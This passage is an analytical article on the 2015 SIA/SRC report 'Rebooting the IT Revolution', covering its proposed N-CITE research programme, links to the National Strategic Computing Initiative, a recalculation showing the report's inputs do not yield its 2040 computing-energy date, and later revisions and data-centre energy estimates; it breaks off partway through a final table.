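# "Rebooting the IT Revolution" (2015): the chip industry's computing-energy projection and research agenda

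## What the report was and what it asked for

*Rebooting the IT Revolution: A Call to Action* (2015) is a report on the future of computing research in the United States by the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) and the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC). The two organizations asked the federal government to join industry and universities in a large research programme, which they named the National Computing and Insight Technologies Ecosystem (N-CITE). Most of the report deals with sensors, memory, networks, security and chip manufacture. Its best-known sentence, in an appendix, projects that by 2040 computing would need more energy than the world produces.

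SIA is the trade and lobbying group of the US chip industry. Five microelectronics pioneers founded it in 1977, and by 2015 its members accounted for 80 percent of American semiconductor production. SRC, founded in 1982, is a non-profit consortium of companies that funds university research on chips, often sharing the cost with federal agencies. In 2015 it was supporting six multi-university centres with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and three more with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

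### Why the industry wanted public money

For fifty years chipmakers had halved the size of the transistor roughly every 18 months, a trend known as Moore's law, which made chips faster and cheaper. For much of that time, shrinking transistors also made chips more energy efficient. A smaller transistor could run at a lower voltage, so a chip could hold more transistors without drawing more power per square millimetre. This stopped working in the mid-2000s. At very low voltages, transistors leak too much current when they are off, so designers could no longer cut the voltage in step with the size, and each new generation produced more heat in the same area.

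SIA and SRC also pointed to the wiring. A leading processor in 2015 contained several kilometres of wire, and wires become less efficient as they shrink. Moving data along them, for instance between memory and logic, already took more than half of the energy a processor used, and smaller transistors do not fix that problem.

The two bodies expected demand to climb steeply. They put the number of sensors attached to objects (the "Internet of Things") at about 50 billion and forecast 32 billion connected devices by 2020. Some of their numbers should be read with caution, because two of their data figures cannot measure the same thing. They forecast that the world would create nearly 30 exabytes of data a year by 2017, an exabyte being 10^18 bytes. A few pages later they put the output of one planned radio telescope, the Square Kilometre Array, at up to 10^20 bits a day, which is 12.5 exabytes.

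### The workshop and the release

The report grew out of a workshop in Washington on 30 and 31 March 2015. SIA and SRC sponsored the workshop, with support from the National Science Foundation (NSF). Of the 49 listed participants, 18 came from companies, including Intel, IBM, Texas Instruments, Micron and ARM, and seven came from SIA and SRC. Seventeen came from government bodies, including NSF, DARPA, NIST, the Departments of Defense and Energy, and the White House science office. Only six came from universities, and one came from Draper Laboratory, a non-profit engineering organization. The steering committee of 22 included no one from a university.

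The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) released the report on 1 September 2015. In the press release, *Tech, Academic Leaders Call for Robust Research Investments* (2015), SIA president John Neuffer argued that the United States could either invest aggressively in research or risk "ceding ground to competitors abroad". The release is about the Internet of Things and American leadership. The 2040 energy projection appears in neither the release nor the report's executive summary.

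### The research areas

Energy-efficient sensing and computing comes first. SIA and SRC wanted technology several orders of magnitude more efficient than the best estimates for mainstream digital chips, and they proposed changing materials, devices and chip layouts together so that data travels less. Sensors are limited by their batteries. The smallest complete sensor node reported by then measured about 10 cubic millimetres, and the target was one. Practical batteries hold about 2,000 joules per cubic centimetre, so a one-cubic-millimetre node that was all battery would store 2 joules, enough to run for about three weeks at one microwatt. The theoretical limit for batteries is only about five times higher, and harvesting energy from the surroundings yields far less power, so the only remaining option is to make the node use less energy.

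Processors worked much faster than memory could supply them with data, so the two bodies favoured, among other remedies, putting simple processing inside the memory itself. They also estimated that the world would want to store more than 3×10^24 bits by 2040, and that flash memory for all of it would take 2.4 billion kilograms of silicon wafers, about a hundred times the supply they projected for that year. (Their own inputs, at 1.63×10^-12 grams of silicon per bit, give 4.9 billion kilograms.) But the estimate assumes a single layer of memory cells on each wafer, with one bit per cell. By 2015 manufacturers were already selling flash memory with dozens of layers on one wafer, which needs much less silicon per bit.

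SIA and SRC expected communication capacity to fall behind storage. In 2014 the world's networks could have carried all stored data in less than a year, but they extrapolated that by 2040 this would take at least 20 years. This is an odd measure, since nobody needs to send all of it. The more practical difficulty is that some sensor data loses its value within milliseconds, so a network has to deliver it immediately even when traffic is heavy. They proposed research on self-organising networks and on radio links between 0.1 and 10 terahertz, well above the frequencies that mobile phones use.

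Cyber-physical systems are computers that control physical things, such as cars or factory machines. They are hard to design because a correct braking command fails if it arrives late, and because roads and machines do things that no programmer anticipated. Engineers therefore needed models that treat the program and the physical process as one system. They also had to decide how far such a system could rely on a distant data centre.

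Security gets worse as the number of connected devices grows. Kevin Kemp of the chipmaker Freescale called the Internet of Things "the largest and most poorly defended cyberattack surface conceived by mankind". SIA and SRC were particularly worried about the chips themselves. Hundreds of engineers at many firms work on a single design, and some of its blocks come from unvetted outside suppliers. Tests at the time checked that a chip did what its designers intended, but not whether it did anything else.

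The manufacturing problem comes from the sensors. Chip factories make flat circuits in very large runs, but a sensor node combines logic, a tiny mechanical sensor, flash memory and a power source, each of which needs its own process. A node smaller than a cubic millimetre has no room for these parts side by side. The workshop's participants looked to three-dimensional printing at near-atomic scale, and to small modular production lines that could make short runs of a new design affordably.

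The two bodies used "insight computing" to mean systems that turn data into advice. The term included machine learning, data analytics and neuromorphic computing, which uses hardware that borrows from the structure of the brain. Avram Bar-Cohen of DARPA supported the case for neuromorphic computing by noting that the brain does the equivalent of some 25 million billion operations a second on about 25 watts. But researchers lacked a model of how the brain computes that an engineer could build from.

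The eighth item was a test platform for the Internet of Things. Researchers had no representative system on which to check or compare their designs, and SIA and SRC wanted one that universities, companies and agencies could all use.

The executive summary lists eight areas, and the Computing Research Association, which represents academic computer science, gave the same number that autumn in *New Report Identifies Fundamental Research Needs for Advancing Internet of Things*. Later in the report, SIA and SRC list seven goals for N-CITE, leaving out the test platform. The press release lists six, leaving out cyber-physical systems as well. SIA and SRC gave no reason for the differences. They may have left out the test platform simply because it is a facility, not a research topic.

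### N-CITE as proposed

The proposal is much less detailed than the list of problems. N-CITE was to be a partnership of government, industry and universities that would coordinate research so that people designing materials, circuits, software and security, who seldom worked together, would do so jointly. SIA and SRC left the detailed priorities to a later roadmap and named no lead agency. They called for "focused funding" but gave no figure, which makes it hard to judge whether the programme would have been worth its cost.

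"Rebooting the IT Revolution" said N-CITE should build on existing efforts, including SRC's centres with DARPA and NIST, the government's BRAIN programme in neuroscience, a corporate initiative called Rebooting Computing at the engineers' society IEEE, and the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal programme that was then choosing "grand challenges" for its next decade. Two of the candidate challenges matched N-CITE closely. One was a device no bigger than a grain of rice that could sense, compute and communicate for ten years without maintenance. The other was a chip 100 times faster than those of the day that used less power.

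SIA and SRC argued for public funding on the grounds that companies invest in the near term and for particular products, and that such investment alone would not produce the advances they described. According to the press release, chip companies put about a fifth of their revenue into research and development, the highest share of any industry. On 2014 sales of $173 billion, that is roughly $35 billion, nearly five times the whole NSF budget of $7.3 billion. The case for federal money therefore depends on the kind of research companies fund rather than the amount they spend. A company cannot keep the results of basic science to itself, so it has reason to underspend on work that may take fifteen years to earn a return and will help its rivals just as much. Many economists accept this argument, but SIA and SRC did not estimate how large the shortfall was or how much federal programmes already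 covered.

SIA and SRC also had an interest in the report's conclusions. SIA lobbies for the companies that would use the research, and SRC manages research of this type. In the report they presented their industry's existing system of joint funding as a model for N-CITE. The officials and professors at the workshop had an interest too, since their agencies and laboratories stood to run the programme or receive its grants. Mihail Roco of NSF, a key architect of the nanotechnology initiative, sat on the steering committee and then praised the report in the press release. These interests are a reason for more care with the forecasts of demand, and with the warning that the innovations would happen elsewhere without substantial American investment. They don't make the engineering wrong, and outsiders can check the limits on wires and batteries, which are matters of physics.

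### The National Strategic Computing Initiative

The federal programme to which SIA and SRC tied N-CITE most closely was very new. President Barack Obama created the National Strategic Computing Initiative (NSCI) on 29 July 2015, four months after the workshop and about a month before the report came out. His executive order, the White House's *Creating a National Strategic Computing Initiative* (2015), concerns high-performance computing, meaning machines for problems that small and medium-sized systems cannot handle. It contains five objectives:

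- to speed up delivery of a "capable exascale" computer, with about 100 times the performance of the 10-petaflop machines of the time across a range of government applications;
- to bring together the technology for simulation and the technology for data analysis;
- to establish, over 15 years, a viable path for supercomputers after current semiconductor technology reaches its limits;
- to strengthen the networks, software, access and workforce around such machines;
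- to build a lasting collaboration in which government, industry and universities share the benefits.

A petaflop is 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, and an exascale machine does a thousand times that. Obama put the Department of Energy, the Department of Defense and NSF in charge, and assigned the intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, to look for alternatives to standard semiconductors. The order carried no money of its own, and everything in it depended on what Congress appropriated.

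SIA and SRC wrote that the NSCI's objectives on exascale machines and on what would follow current semiconductors corresponded with those of N-CITE. The NSCI was about the largest computers in the country, while N-CITE also covered sensors the size of a sand grain, and its work on terahertz radio and security for household devices had no obvious place in Obama's order. The two really overlap only in the third objective, finding a successor to current semiconductors, because supercomputers and sensors both need something better than the next smaller transistor.

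The exascale objective has gone well. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *High-Performance Computing* (2021) that the Department of Energy had committed $2.2 billion to exascale computing from fiscal 2016 through 2020. The money supported three machines, Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan, which all now run at exascale and held the top three places in TOP500's world ranking, *November 2025* (2025). A Chinese machine, LineShine, overtook them in June 2026. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) puts it first again in November, at 2.198 exaflops, with the three American machines second to fourth.

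The GAO auditors noted that exascale computers were once expected to need their own power plants. The three American machines do not, though power remains a difficulty. The ranking uses Linpack, a benchmark that suits these machines well, and El Capitan reaches 1.809 exaflops on it. On a second benchmark, which depends much more on fetching data from memory, TOP500 lists El Capitan at 17.41 petaflops, about one percent as much. Moving data is still the bottleneck that SIA and SRC described. Obama asked for a hundredfold gain "across a range of applications", so a Linpack score alone is not enough to determine whether the machines have met the objective.

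Progress on the third objective is much harder to see. Agencies funded quantum computing, new kinds of data storage and other alternatives, but some of the officials and outside experts whom the GAO auditors questioned said that the technologies were at too early a stage for them to judge progress easily. The auditors also found that agencies had acted on all 71 efforts in the initiative's 2016 strategic plan, but that 69 were still "ongoing". Agencies had generally received no new funds for the efforts and had mostly counted existing programmes that fit the plan.

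The NSCI was then replaced by successors but never formally ended. A federal committee reduced its five objectives to three in 2019. The National Science and Technology Council's *Pioneering the Future Advanced Computing Ecosystem* (2020) replaced the 2016 plan, putting more weight on software, data and workforce and dropping the separate objective for exascale. The White House science office added an implementation roadmap in May 2022, but it lacked performance measures, according to the follow-up page for GAO's *High-Performance Computing*. In its *FY 2021–2023 Progress Report on Pioneering the Future Advanced Computing Ecosystem* (2024), released in June 2024, the council listed significant investments in quantum and brain-inspired computing and conceded that the agencies' systems were still only loosely connected.

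The initiative's official page, NITRD's *National Strategic Computing Initiative (NSCI)*, is still online, but its newest entry is a conference session from November 2021. Federal attention has moved to the Genesis Mission, which President Donald Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI (Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025) reproduces the order). The programme runs largely on the national laboratories' supercomputers, according to Nextgov's *AI, quantum computing, fusion energy remain Energy's top research priorities* (2025). GovCIO Media's *White House Lays Out 'Golden Age' AI Vision for American Science* reports that the White House has since made it the central hub for AI-driven federal research, with more than $5 billion in commitments.

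## How the 2040 energy projection was calculated

The projection takes up less than two pages in Appendix A4 of the 2015 report. SIA and SRC estimated how much computing the world would do in 2040, converted this into a number of switching events inside chips, multiplied that number by the energy each event uses, and compared the total with world energy production. However, the calculation does not produce the year 2040 when it is repeated with the inputs printed in the report.

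### Transitions, throughput and the Landauer limit

A chip computes by switching its transistors on and off. One switch of a binary element between 0 and 1 is a bit transition. SIA and SRC took their way of counting transitions from a book chapter by Victor Zhirnov and Ralph Cavin, both of SRC, and the physicist Luca Gammaitoni. Zhirnov, Cavin and Gammaitoni (2014), in *Minimum Energy of Computing, Fundamental Considerations*, define a chip's binary throughput as the largest number of transitions it could make in a second:

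binary throughput = number of transistors × clock frequency

This is an upper limit, since it assumes every transistor switches at every clock tick. In practice most don't, and the chapter assumes about a quarter do. Dividing a machine's power by its binary throughput gives its energy per bit, in joules.

Most of that energy goes into charging and discharging the small capacitances of transistors and wires. A full cycle uses CV², where C is the capacitance and V the voltage. While transistors and voltages were shrinking together, the energy used each time a transistor switched fell roughly with the cube of its size. Zhirnov and colleagues estimated that by the time they wrote their chapter, the transistors' own switching accounted for only 20 to 30 percent of a processor's energy, and wires and leakage accounted for much of the rest.

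Physics also sets a lower limit, which Rolf Landauer of IBM described in 1961. Erasing a bit means putting a switch that could be in either of two states into one known state. This halves its number of possible states, so its entropy falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy cannot fall, so the switch has to give off at least kT ln 2 of heat to surroundings at temperature T. At room temperature this is about 3×10^-21 J.

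Strictly, the limit applies only to operations that lose information. A NAND gate loses information because it turns two input bits into one output bit. A NOT gate only flips a bit, so in theory it could use almost no energy if it ran slowly enough. SIA and SRC applied the limit to every transition, which is a reasonable simplification for ordinary chips because they dissipate the energy of each transition whether or not it loses information.

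### World computing capacity in 2040

The estimate of future computing comes from an inventory of the world's computers between 1986 and 2007. In *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (2011), Hilbert and López found that general-purpose computers could together carry out 6.4×10^18 instructions per second in 2007, or 6.4×10^12 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). These computers include personal computers, servers, phones and game consoles. Their combined capacity had grown by 58 percent a year. A follow-up article by Hilbert and López, *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute Information* (2012), gives 61 percent.

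If capacity grew 58 percent a year, it would reach 2.3×10^19 MIPS in 2040, and at 61 percent it would reach about 4×10^19. SIA and SRC published a figure of about 5×10^19, which is close enough for an extrapolation of 33 years from 21 years of data. The inventory measures the hardware's capacity rather than its use, so a laptop that sits closed all day counts in full.

General-purpose computers were also a small and shrinking part of the total. Hilbert and López estimated that special-purpose chips had 97 percent of the world's computing capacity in 2007 and were growing by 86 percent a year. These chips include graphics processors, the microcontrollers in cars and kitchen appliances, and the signal processors in modems. SIA and SRC projected about 5×10^23 MIPS for all computing in 2040, so general-purpose computers would carry out only one instruction in ten thousand.

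### From instructions to transitions

To get from instructions to transitions, SIA and SRC used a formula fitted to real chips. Zhirnov and colleagues compared the binary throughput of 39 processors, which ten companies had produced between 1971 and 2011, with the number of instructions per second that each could carry out on standard tests. They found that

instructions per second ≈ 0.1 × (binary throughput)^0.64

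SIA and SRC turned this around:

binary throughput ≈ 3×10^10 × MIPS^1.56

The new exponent is 1/0.64. The chapter's rounded constants would give a leading coefficient of about 9×10^10 instead of 3×10^10, but a small change to the 0.1 is enough to explain the difference.

Because the exponent is greater than 1, faster chips need more transitions for each instruction. A chip that is twice as fast makes about three times as many transitions, and one that is ten times as fast makes 36 times as many. In the chapter's table of processors, Intel's Pentium of 1994 had 3.1 million transistors, ran at 100 MHz and carried out 188 million instructions per second, which works out at about 1.6 million counted transitions per instruction. The number for the Intel Core i7 2600K of 2011 is 31 million. Designers had used many of the extra transistors for things like larger on-chip memories, which make a chip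 faster but not in proportion to their size.

The fit is very good for data that cover so many orders of magnitude (R² is 0.98), and both publications suggest that it may reflect a fundamental law. Individual chips can still differ widely from the formula. The VIA C7 of 2005, for example, has a binary throughput nine times higher than the formula gives. Zhirnov and colleagues cite estimates that the brain does the equivalent of 10^14 instructions and 10^19 transitions per second, whereas a processor on the fitted line would need nearly 10^23 transitions per second for the same work. Such estimates for the brain are very rough, but a gap of almost four orders of magnitude suggests that the exponent describes how engineers have built processors rather than computing in general.

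SIA and SRC had no such formula for special-purpose chips, so they doubled the general-purpose result to account for those chips "at least partially". This is hard to defend because they also projected that special-purpose chips would carry out 10,000 times as many instructions as general-purpose ones in 2040. Doubling is enough only if each special-purpose instruction takes about a ten-thousandth as many transitions as a general-purpose one, and they gave no evidence that it does.

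### From transitions to energy

The last step is to multiply the number of transitions in a year by the energy per bit. SIA and SRC used 10^-14 J, which they called the benchmark and described as the lower edge for mainstream systems of the time. They meant this figure to cover a whole system, including logic, memory and input/output. The chart of the results also has a line for a target of 10^-17 J and another for the Landauer limit. The target is their estimate of the practical lower limit for a complete system. They cited the 2014 chapter for it but did not show how they got it.

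The target is a limit for electronics with wires, and living cells use much less energy. Zhirnov and colleagues calculated that an *E. coli* bacterium uses only about 10^-20 J per equivalent operation, including memory, input and output. They estimated that sending one bit along a one-centimetre wire on a chip takes at least 10^-16 J, ten thousand times as much.

SIA and SRC kept the benchmark constant through 2040, so the line shows what would happen if efficiency stopped improving. They used it to argue for research that would improve efficiency. Celia Merzbacher, an SRC vice president who sat on the workshop's steering committee, described the chart in Semiconductor Engineering's *Running Out Of Energy?* (2016) as "obviously a back-of-the-envelope extrapolation that is meant to make a point". She added that nobody expected computing to use all of the world's energy.

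The constant benchmark is unrealistic as a forecast because it assumes no further improvement. Between the Pentium of 1994 and the Core i7 of 2011, energy per counted transition fell from 3.3×10^-14 J to 2.4×10^-17 J, a factor of about 1,350 in 17 years. There were good reasons to expect progress to slow after that, though not to stop. Voltages had nearly stopped falling, and Zhirnov and colleagues expected the energy per bit of whole systems to improve less than that of single devices.

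Reaching the target would cut energy use by a factor of 1,000 at any given date. If transitions grow by 58 percent a year, that reduction would delay the crossing by 15 years. Going from the benchmark to the Landauer limit would delay it by about 33 years.

### Testing the benchmark on a real processor

The Core i7 2600K is a desktop processor with 1.16×10^9 transistors. It runs at 3.4 GHz and uses 95 watts. Its binary throughput is therefore

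1.16×10^9 × 3.4×10^9 = 3.9×10^18 transitions per second

and its energy per bit is

95 W ÷ 3.9×10^18 per second = 2.4×10^-17 J

The benchmark is about 400 times higher. If each counted transition used 10^-14 J, a computer with this processor would draw 39 kilowatts, far more than a household socket can supply.

Zhirnov and colleagues list a higher value for the same chip, 10^-16 J, because they divide the power by only the quarter of the transistors they assume are switching. This is a better estimate of the energy a real transition uses. However, SIA and SRC's formula includes all the transitions a chip could make, so 2.4×10^-17 J is the right number to compare with the benchmark. By that measure, processors passed the benchmark in the 1990s. Intel's Pentium Pro of 1996 was at 3.2×10^-14 J and the PowerPC 750 of 1997 was at 4.7×10^-15 J.

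The benchmark is for a whole system and the 95 watts are for the processor alone, but memory does not explain the difference. Reading one bit from main memory takes 3 to 6×10^-11 J, over a million times more than a counted transition in the processor. Reading one bit for every 4,000 transitions would bring the average to about 10^-14 J, but the Core i7 would then have to read around 120 terabytes per second. Its memory connection carries at most 21 gigabytes per second, which uses about 7 watts.

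The chapter also gives a whole-system example: Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson used about 200 kilowatts, and Zhirnov and colleagues put its binary throughput at about 10^22 transitions per second, which gives 2×10^-17 J per transition. Their throughput is probably too high, because they count 1.2 billion transistors for each of Watson's roughly 3,000 processor cores. A complete POWER7 chip has 1.2 billion transistors and eight cores. The corrected figure is 1.3×10^-16 J per transition, still almost 80 times below the benchmark.

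One remark in the chapter implies a value close to the benchmark. Zhirnov and colleagues write that main memory uses 10,000 times more energy per bit than microprocessors do at the system level, which implies about 4×10^-15 J per bit for the microprocessors. SIA and SRC may have had a value like this in mind, but it doesn't agree with the chapter's own table, where the values for all processors from 2008 onwards are more than ten times lower.

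### Whether the inputs give 2040

The text of Appendix A4 doesn't give a number for world energy production. Power Magazine's *Computers May Need More Power than the World Can Generate by 2040* gives about 8.6×10^20 J for 2040, based on a 2016 outlook by the US Energy Information Administration. At 10^-14 J per transition, computing would use that much energy with 8.6×10^34 transitions a year. SIA and SRC's chart must therefore show roughly 10^35 transitions a year in 2040 if computing's energy use is to overtake world energy production then.

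The inputs printed by SIA and SRC give far more. They published the result as charts without showing the calculation, so the figures below are a new calculation from those inputs.

The formula describes only single chips. Two identical processors carry out twice as many instructions as one and make twice as many transitions, but adding their speeds together and putting the sum into the formula gives three times as many transitions. The worldwide result therefore depends on how many machines share the work, which SIA and SRC did not specify.

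Small machines give the lowest energy total. If the 5×10^19 MIPS projected for 2040 came from 5×10^19 machines of 1 MIPS each, about the speed of a late-1970s minicomputer, each machine would make 3×10^10 transitions per second. Together they would make 1.5×10^30 transitions per second, or 4.7×10^37 in a year. At the benchmark energy per transition, this would take 4.7×10^23 J, about 550 times world energy production, before the doubling for special-purpose chips.

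The table compares this case with two others. It includes the doubling, and its date for the crossing is based on capacity growing 58 percent a year from its 2007 level.

| Machines that share the world's computing | Energy needed in 2040 | Year it passes 8.6×10^20 J |
|---|---|---|
| One giant machine | 1×10^35 J | 1996 |
| Machines as fast as a Core i7 2600K | 7×10^26 J | 2012 |
| Machines of 1 MIPS | 9.5×10^23 J | 2026 |

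In the first case, computing would need about eight times the energy that the Sun gives off in a year. The first two dates had passed before SIA and SRC published, so neither can be what they meant. For the crossing to fall in 2040, each machine would have to carry out only about four instructions per second, when even the first microprocessors, in 1971, carried out tens of thousands.

SIA and SRC may have made adjustments that they did not mention. They could have assumed that computers are idle part of the time, but moving the 1-MIPS case to 2040 would require them to be idle 99.9 percent of the time. A reader's comment under the Semiconductor Engineering article points out that the chart keeps world energy production flat at its 2010 level, but computing grows so quickly that this brings the crossing forward by only about a year. Using the target of 10^-17 J per transition instead of the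 benchmark does give 2040, when the 1-MIPS machines would need 9.5×10^20 J, just above world production. This match could easily be a coincidence, and using the target would contradict the appendix, which applies the date to the benchmark.

Later numbers from the two organizations are also inconsistent with the 2015 calculation. Slides for SIA and SRC's *Decadal Plan for Semiconductors* (2021) put the number of transitions worldwide at about 10^35 in 2018. Using the 2015 benchmark, computing would have used 10^21 J that year, more than the world was expected to produce in 2040. The slides give about 10^18 J, a thousand times less.

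Computing's energy use can be estimated more simply, without the formula or the benchmark, from the efficiency of one processor. The Core i7 2600K uses 95 watts to deliver 128,000 MIPS. If all general-purpose computing in 2040 ran on processors with that efficiency, at full speed and all year, it would take 1.2×10^24 J, or about 1,400 times world energy production, and computing's energy use would pass world production in 2026. SIA and SRC were therefore right that computing could not keep growing by 58 percent a year without large gains in efficiency, but the inputs they printed do not produce the date of 2040.

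## Objections to the projection and the record since 2015

SIA and SRC meant the 2040 date as an argument for research. Celia Merzbacher of SRC called the chart a back-of-the-envelope extrapolation and told Semiconductor Engineering in March 2016 that the question was how to "do more with less". Much of the wider press coverage that summer treated the projection as a forecast.

### The headlines of 2016

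The press coverage was prompted by the last edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), a forecast of chip technology by experts from the United States, Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan. Power Magazine credited the 2040 sentence to the ITRS, as did the technology news site The Register in an article quoted in *End of Moore's Law* (DSHR's Blog, 2016). ScienceAlert correctly credited it to SIA's report of the year before. The mix-up is understandable because SIA was involved in both documents, but it made a sentence from an appendix seem to have the authority of an international roadmap.

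Some of the coverage also changed "energy" to "electricity". The Register wrote that computing would need "more electricity than the world can produce". People also use energy by burning fuel directly in cars, boilers and furnaces. Electricity makes up about 20 percent of final energy consumption, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA's) *As risks multiply in a world thirsty for energy*. The agency's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts world electricity use in 2025 at 28,600 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 1.03×10^20 J. That is about an eighth of the 8.6×10^20 J of energy that the world was expected to produce in 2040.

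If computing needed all of the world's energy, it would also need more than all of its electricity, so the claim about electricity follows from the original claim about energy. It is a weaker claim, however, and would come true sooner. If the amount of computing grows by 58 percent a year at constant efficiency and its energy use reaches 8.6×10^20 J in 2040, that use would pass the world's 2025 electricity use in about 2035. Replacing energy with electricity matters more when judging how much computing uses now, because the same number of joules is several times larger as a share of electricity than as a share of energy.

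Power Magazine made a more serious mistake when it wrote that chips become less energy efficient as they become more powerful. Intel's 1994 Pentium used about 5×10^-8 J per instruction, while its 2011 Core i7 2600K used about 7×10^-10 J, roughly 70 times less.

The projection was still being repeated after the press coverage ended. In 2022 Bilge Yildiz, a professor of nuclear and materials engineering at MIT, told a workshop that, on the existing trajectory, computing's energy use would reach the world's energy production capacity by 2040. Schorow (2022), in *How can we reduce the carbon footprint of global computing?*, traces the projection to SRC's later research plan.

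### Objections to the premises

Chris Rowen, a chief technology officer at the chip-design company Cadence, told Semiconductor Engineering that the result depended heavily on the exponent of 1.56. He expected people to meet much of the new demand by using more processors instead of faster ones, so energy use would grow roughly in line with demand. With an exponent of 1.0, he said, the crisis would be "decades further out".

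The inputs that SIA and SRC printed support him on the size of the effect. An exponent of 1.0 gives the same total as dividing the world's computing among machines of 1 MIPS each, and it moves the crossing to 2026, from 1996 if one giant machine did all the computing. The best reply is that processors working together have to exchange data, which also uses energy. Putting several processor cores on one chip also left the exponent almost unchanged. In *New compute trajectories for energy efficiency* (2021), Victor Zhirnov of SRC extended the fit to processors from 2019 and got 0.63 instead of 0.64. But this result covers only single chips, and the world's total also grows because people buy more of them.

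Rowen also thought that SIA and SRC had underestimated the benefit of special-purpose chips, such as graphics processors, which are often 10 to 100 times more efficient than general-purpose ones. He is right about their efficiency, but the report's own inputs imply that it underestimated their energy use. It projected that special-purpose chips would execute 10,000 times as many instructions as general-purpose ones. Even if they were 100 times more efficient, they would use 100 times as much energy as all general-purpose computing, whereas the report doubled its estimate to include them, which allowed only for an equal amount. His argument can still hold because many special-purpose chips, such as those in kitchen appliances, are idle most of the time. In his 2021 slides, Zhirnov conceded only that graphics processors and other specialised chips reduce the number of transitions and push the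 energy limit further into the future.

Drew Wingard of Sonics, a company that designed the connections inside chips, disputed the idea that efficiency was running out of room to improve. The chart showed a gap of about seven orders of magnitude between current systems and the Landauer limit. He suggested running circuits more slowly and in parallel, which allows a lower voltage, and moving processors closer to memory so that data travels less. But much of the gap was an artefact of the benchmark. The Core i7 2600K was already only about four orders of magnitude above the limit, and wires make the last few very hard to close. Wingard's suggestions are still good because they also reduce the energy used to move data, which a count of transitions in the processor does not measure well.

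The constant benchmark was the weakest premise, and the strongest published evidence against it comes from data centres. Eric Masanet, Jonathan Koomey and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2020 that the world's data centres used 205 TWh in 2018, only 6 percent more than in 2010, although the number of computing workloads they ran had grown by 550 percent. Masanet and Koomey criticised extrapolations that multiply energy use by the growth in demand and ignore efficiency. However, part of the saving was a one-time gain from moving work out of small, poorly used server rooms into large data centres.

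Rowen's remaining objection was that high prices would stop the growth of computing long before it used all of the world's energy. When something becomes scarce, it gets more expensive, and people use less of it or find a substitute. As an example, he said that anyone who assumed that the whole world would drive as much as Americans, in cars that did 5 miles to the gallon, would have predicted that oil would run out by 2020. SIA and SRC could accept this objection and still have a case for research, because energy costs that held back computing would hurt the chip industry and its customers.

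### SRC's revised projection

SRC and SIA accepted this objection in their next plan for chip research. In the *Interim Report for the Decadal Plan for Semiconductors* (2020), they wrote that if the energy used by computing kept growing exponentially, "market dynamics will limit the growth of the computational capacity". A dashed line on their new chart shows energy use flattening out for this reason. The full plan of January 2021 contains the same concession. The University of Glasgow's *Low carbon and sustainable computing* quotes it and describes it as merely an acknowledgement of reality.

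They also dropped the constant benchmark. In the main line of the new chart, devices keep getting more efficient, and the energy used by general-purpose computing grows by 26 percent a year, doubling about every three years, while world energy production grows by about 2 percent a year. The interim report gives the energy per transition in current processors as about 10^-17 J, a thousandth of the 2015 benchmark, though that benchmark was meant to cover whole systems.

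Zhirnov's slides still give the date as 2040, but whether the new numbers support it depends on the starting value for computing's energy use. If that use doubled every three years from the slides' figure of 10^18 J in 2018, it would overtake world energy production in about 2048. But the slides also give a current value of 10^-16 J per transition. Multiplied by that year's 10^35 transitions, this gives 10^19 J and moves the crossing to about 2037. According to the Glasgow page, the plan's curves show computing using a little under 10 percent of world electricity, rising to about 30 percent by 2040. Ten percent of world electricity is close to 10^19 J, so the chart probably uses the higher starting value.

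The interim report's projection of nearly 10^44 transitions in 2050 also cannot be right for conventional chips. Even at the Landauer limit, that many transitions would take 3×10^23 J, more than 300 times the world energy production expected for 2040. Going from 10^35 transitions in 2018 to 10^44 in 2050 requires growth of about 91 percent a year, much faster than the 58 percent measured for computing capacity. Applying the exponent of 1.56 to the world's total capacity gives about the higher rate, which suggests that SRC and SIA had repeated the step Rowen objected to.

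SRC and SIA proposed changing the exponent in the original formula. If it rose from 0.64 to 1, a faster chip would need no more transitions per instruction than a slow one. They wrote that raising the exponent by only about 30 percent would make computing a million times more efficient. For a processor as fast as the Core i7 2600K, the formula gives a gain of about 23,000 times, and a millionfold gain requires a processor about 34,000 times faster than that.

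These gains also assume that the formula's other constant stays at 0.1. With an exponent of 1, an instruction would then take only ten transitions, which is implausibly few because a single number in a modern processor is 64 bits long. Zhirnov's slides include a more plausible line, drawn through rough estimates for the brain, with an exponent of 0.91 and a much smaller constant. A processor on that line with the speed of the Core i7 would need about 53,000 transitions per instruction, roughly 1,200 times fewer than the current formula gives.

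Nobody knows how to build a computer with an exponent of 0.9 or 1. SRC and SIA conceded that they did not understand why the exponent has the value it does. In *From Decadal Plan to actionable all-industry Roadmap* (2022), Zhirnov kept that goal and asked whether AI, brain-inspired chips or quantum computers could reach it, but did not answer the question.

### How much energy computing uses now

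The best current figures are for data centres. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from April 2026, puts their electricity use at 485 TWh in 2025, up 17 percent from 2024. The agency expects 950 TWh in 2030, about 3 percent of the world's electricity. Its *Energy demand from AI*, published a year earlier, forecast 945 TWh for 2030.

Other estimates are higher. McCarthy (2026) reports that the Energy Institute, a professional body that publishes a yearly statistical review, estimated that American data centres used nearly 313 TWh in 2025, almost 40 percent of the total for data centres worldwide. This implies a world total of about 780 TWh, 60 percent more than the IEA's figure for the same year.

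These figures all exclude phones, personal computers and the networks that connect them, which a total for computing should include. The Glasgow page gives about 3,000 TWh a year for all computing and communication technology around 2020, including 1,500 TWh for networks and 560 TWh for televisions. This total is useful as an upper estimate but is probably too high, because it relies partly on projections from 2015, and its 700 TWh for data centres is well above what the IEA found five years later.

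The table converts these figures to joules. The IEA equates 13×10^18 J with 3 percent of the world's final energy consumption, so the total is about 4.3×10^20 J. Every row uses this total. The last column shows the factor by which each figure would have to grow to equal the 8.6×10^20 J of world energy production expected for 2040.

| Estimate | Energy per year | Share of world electricity | Share of world final energy | Growth needed to reach 8.6×10^20 J |
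|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres, 2025 (IEA) | 1.7×10^18 J | 1.7% | 0.4% | 490 times |
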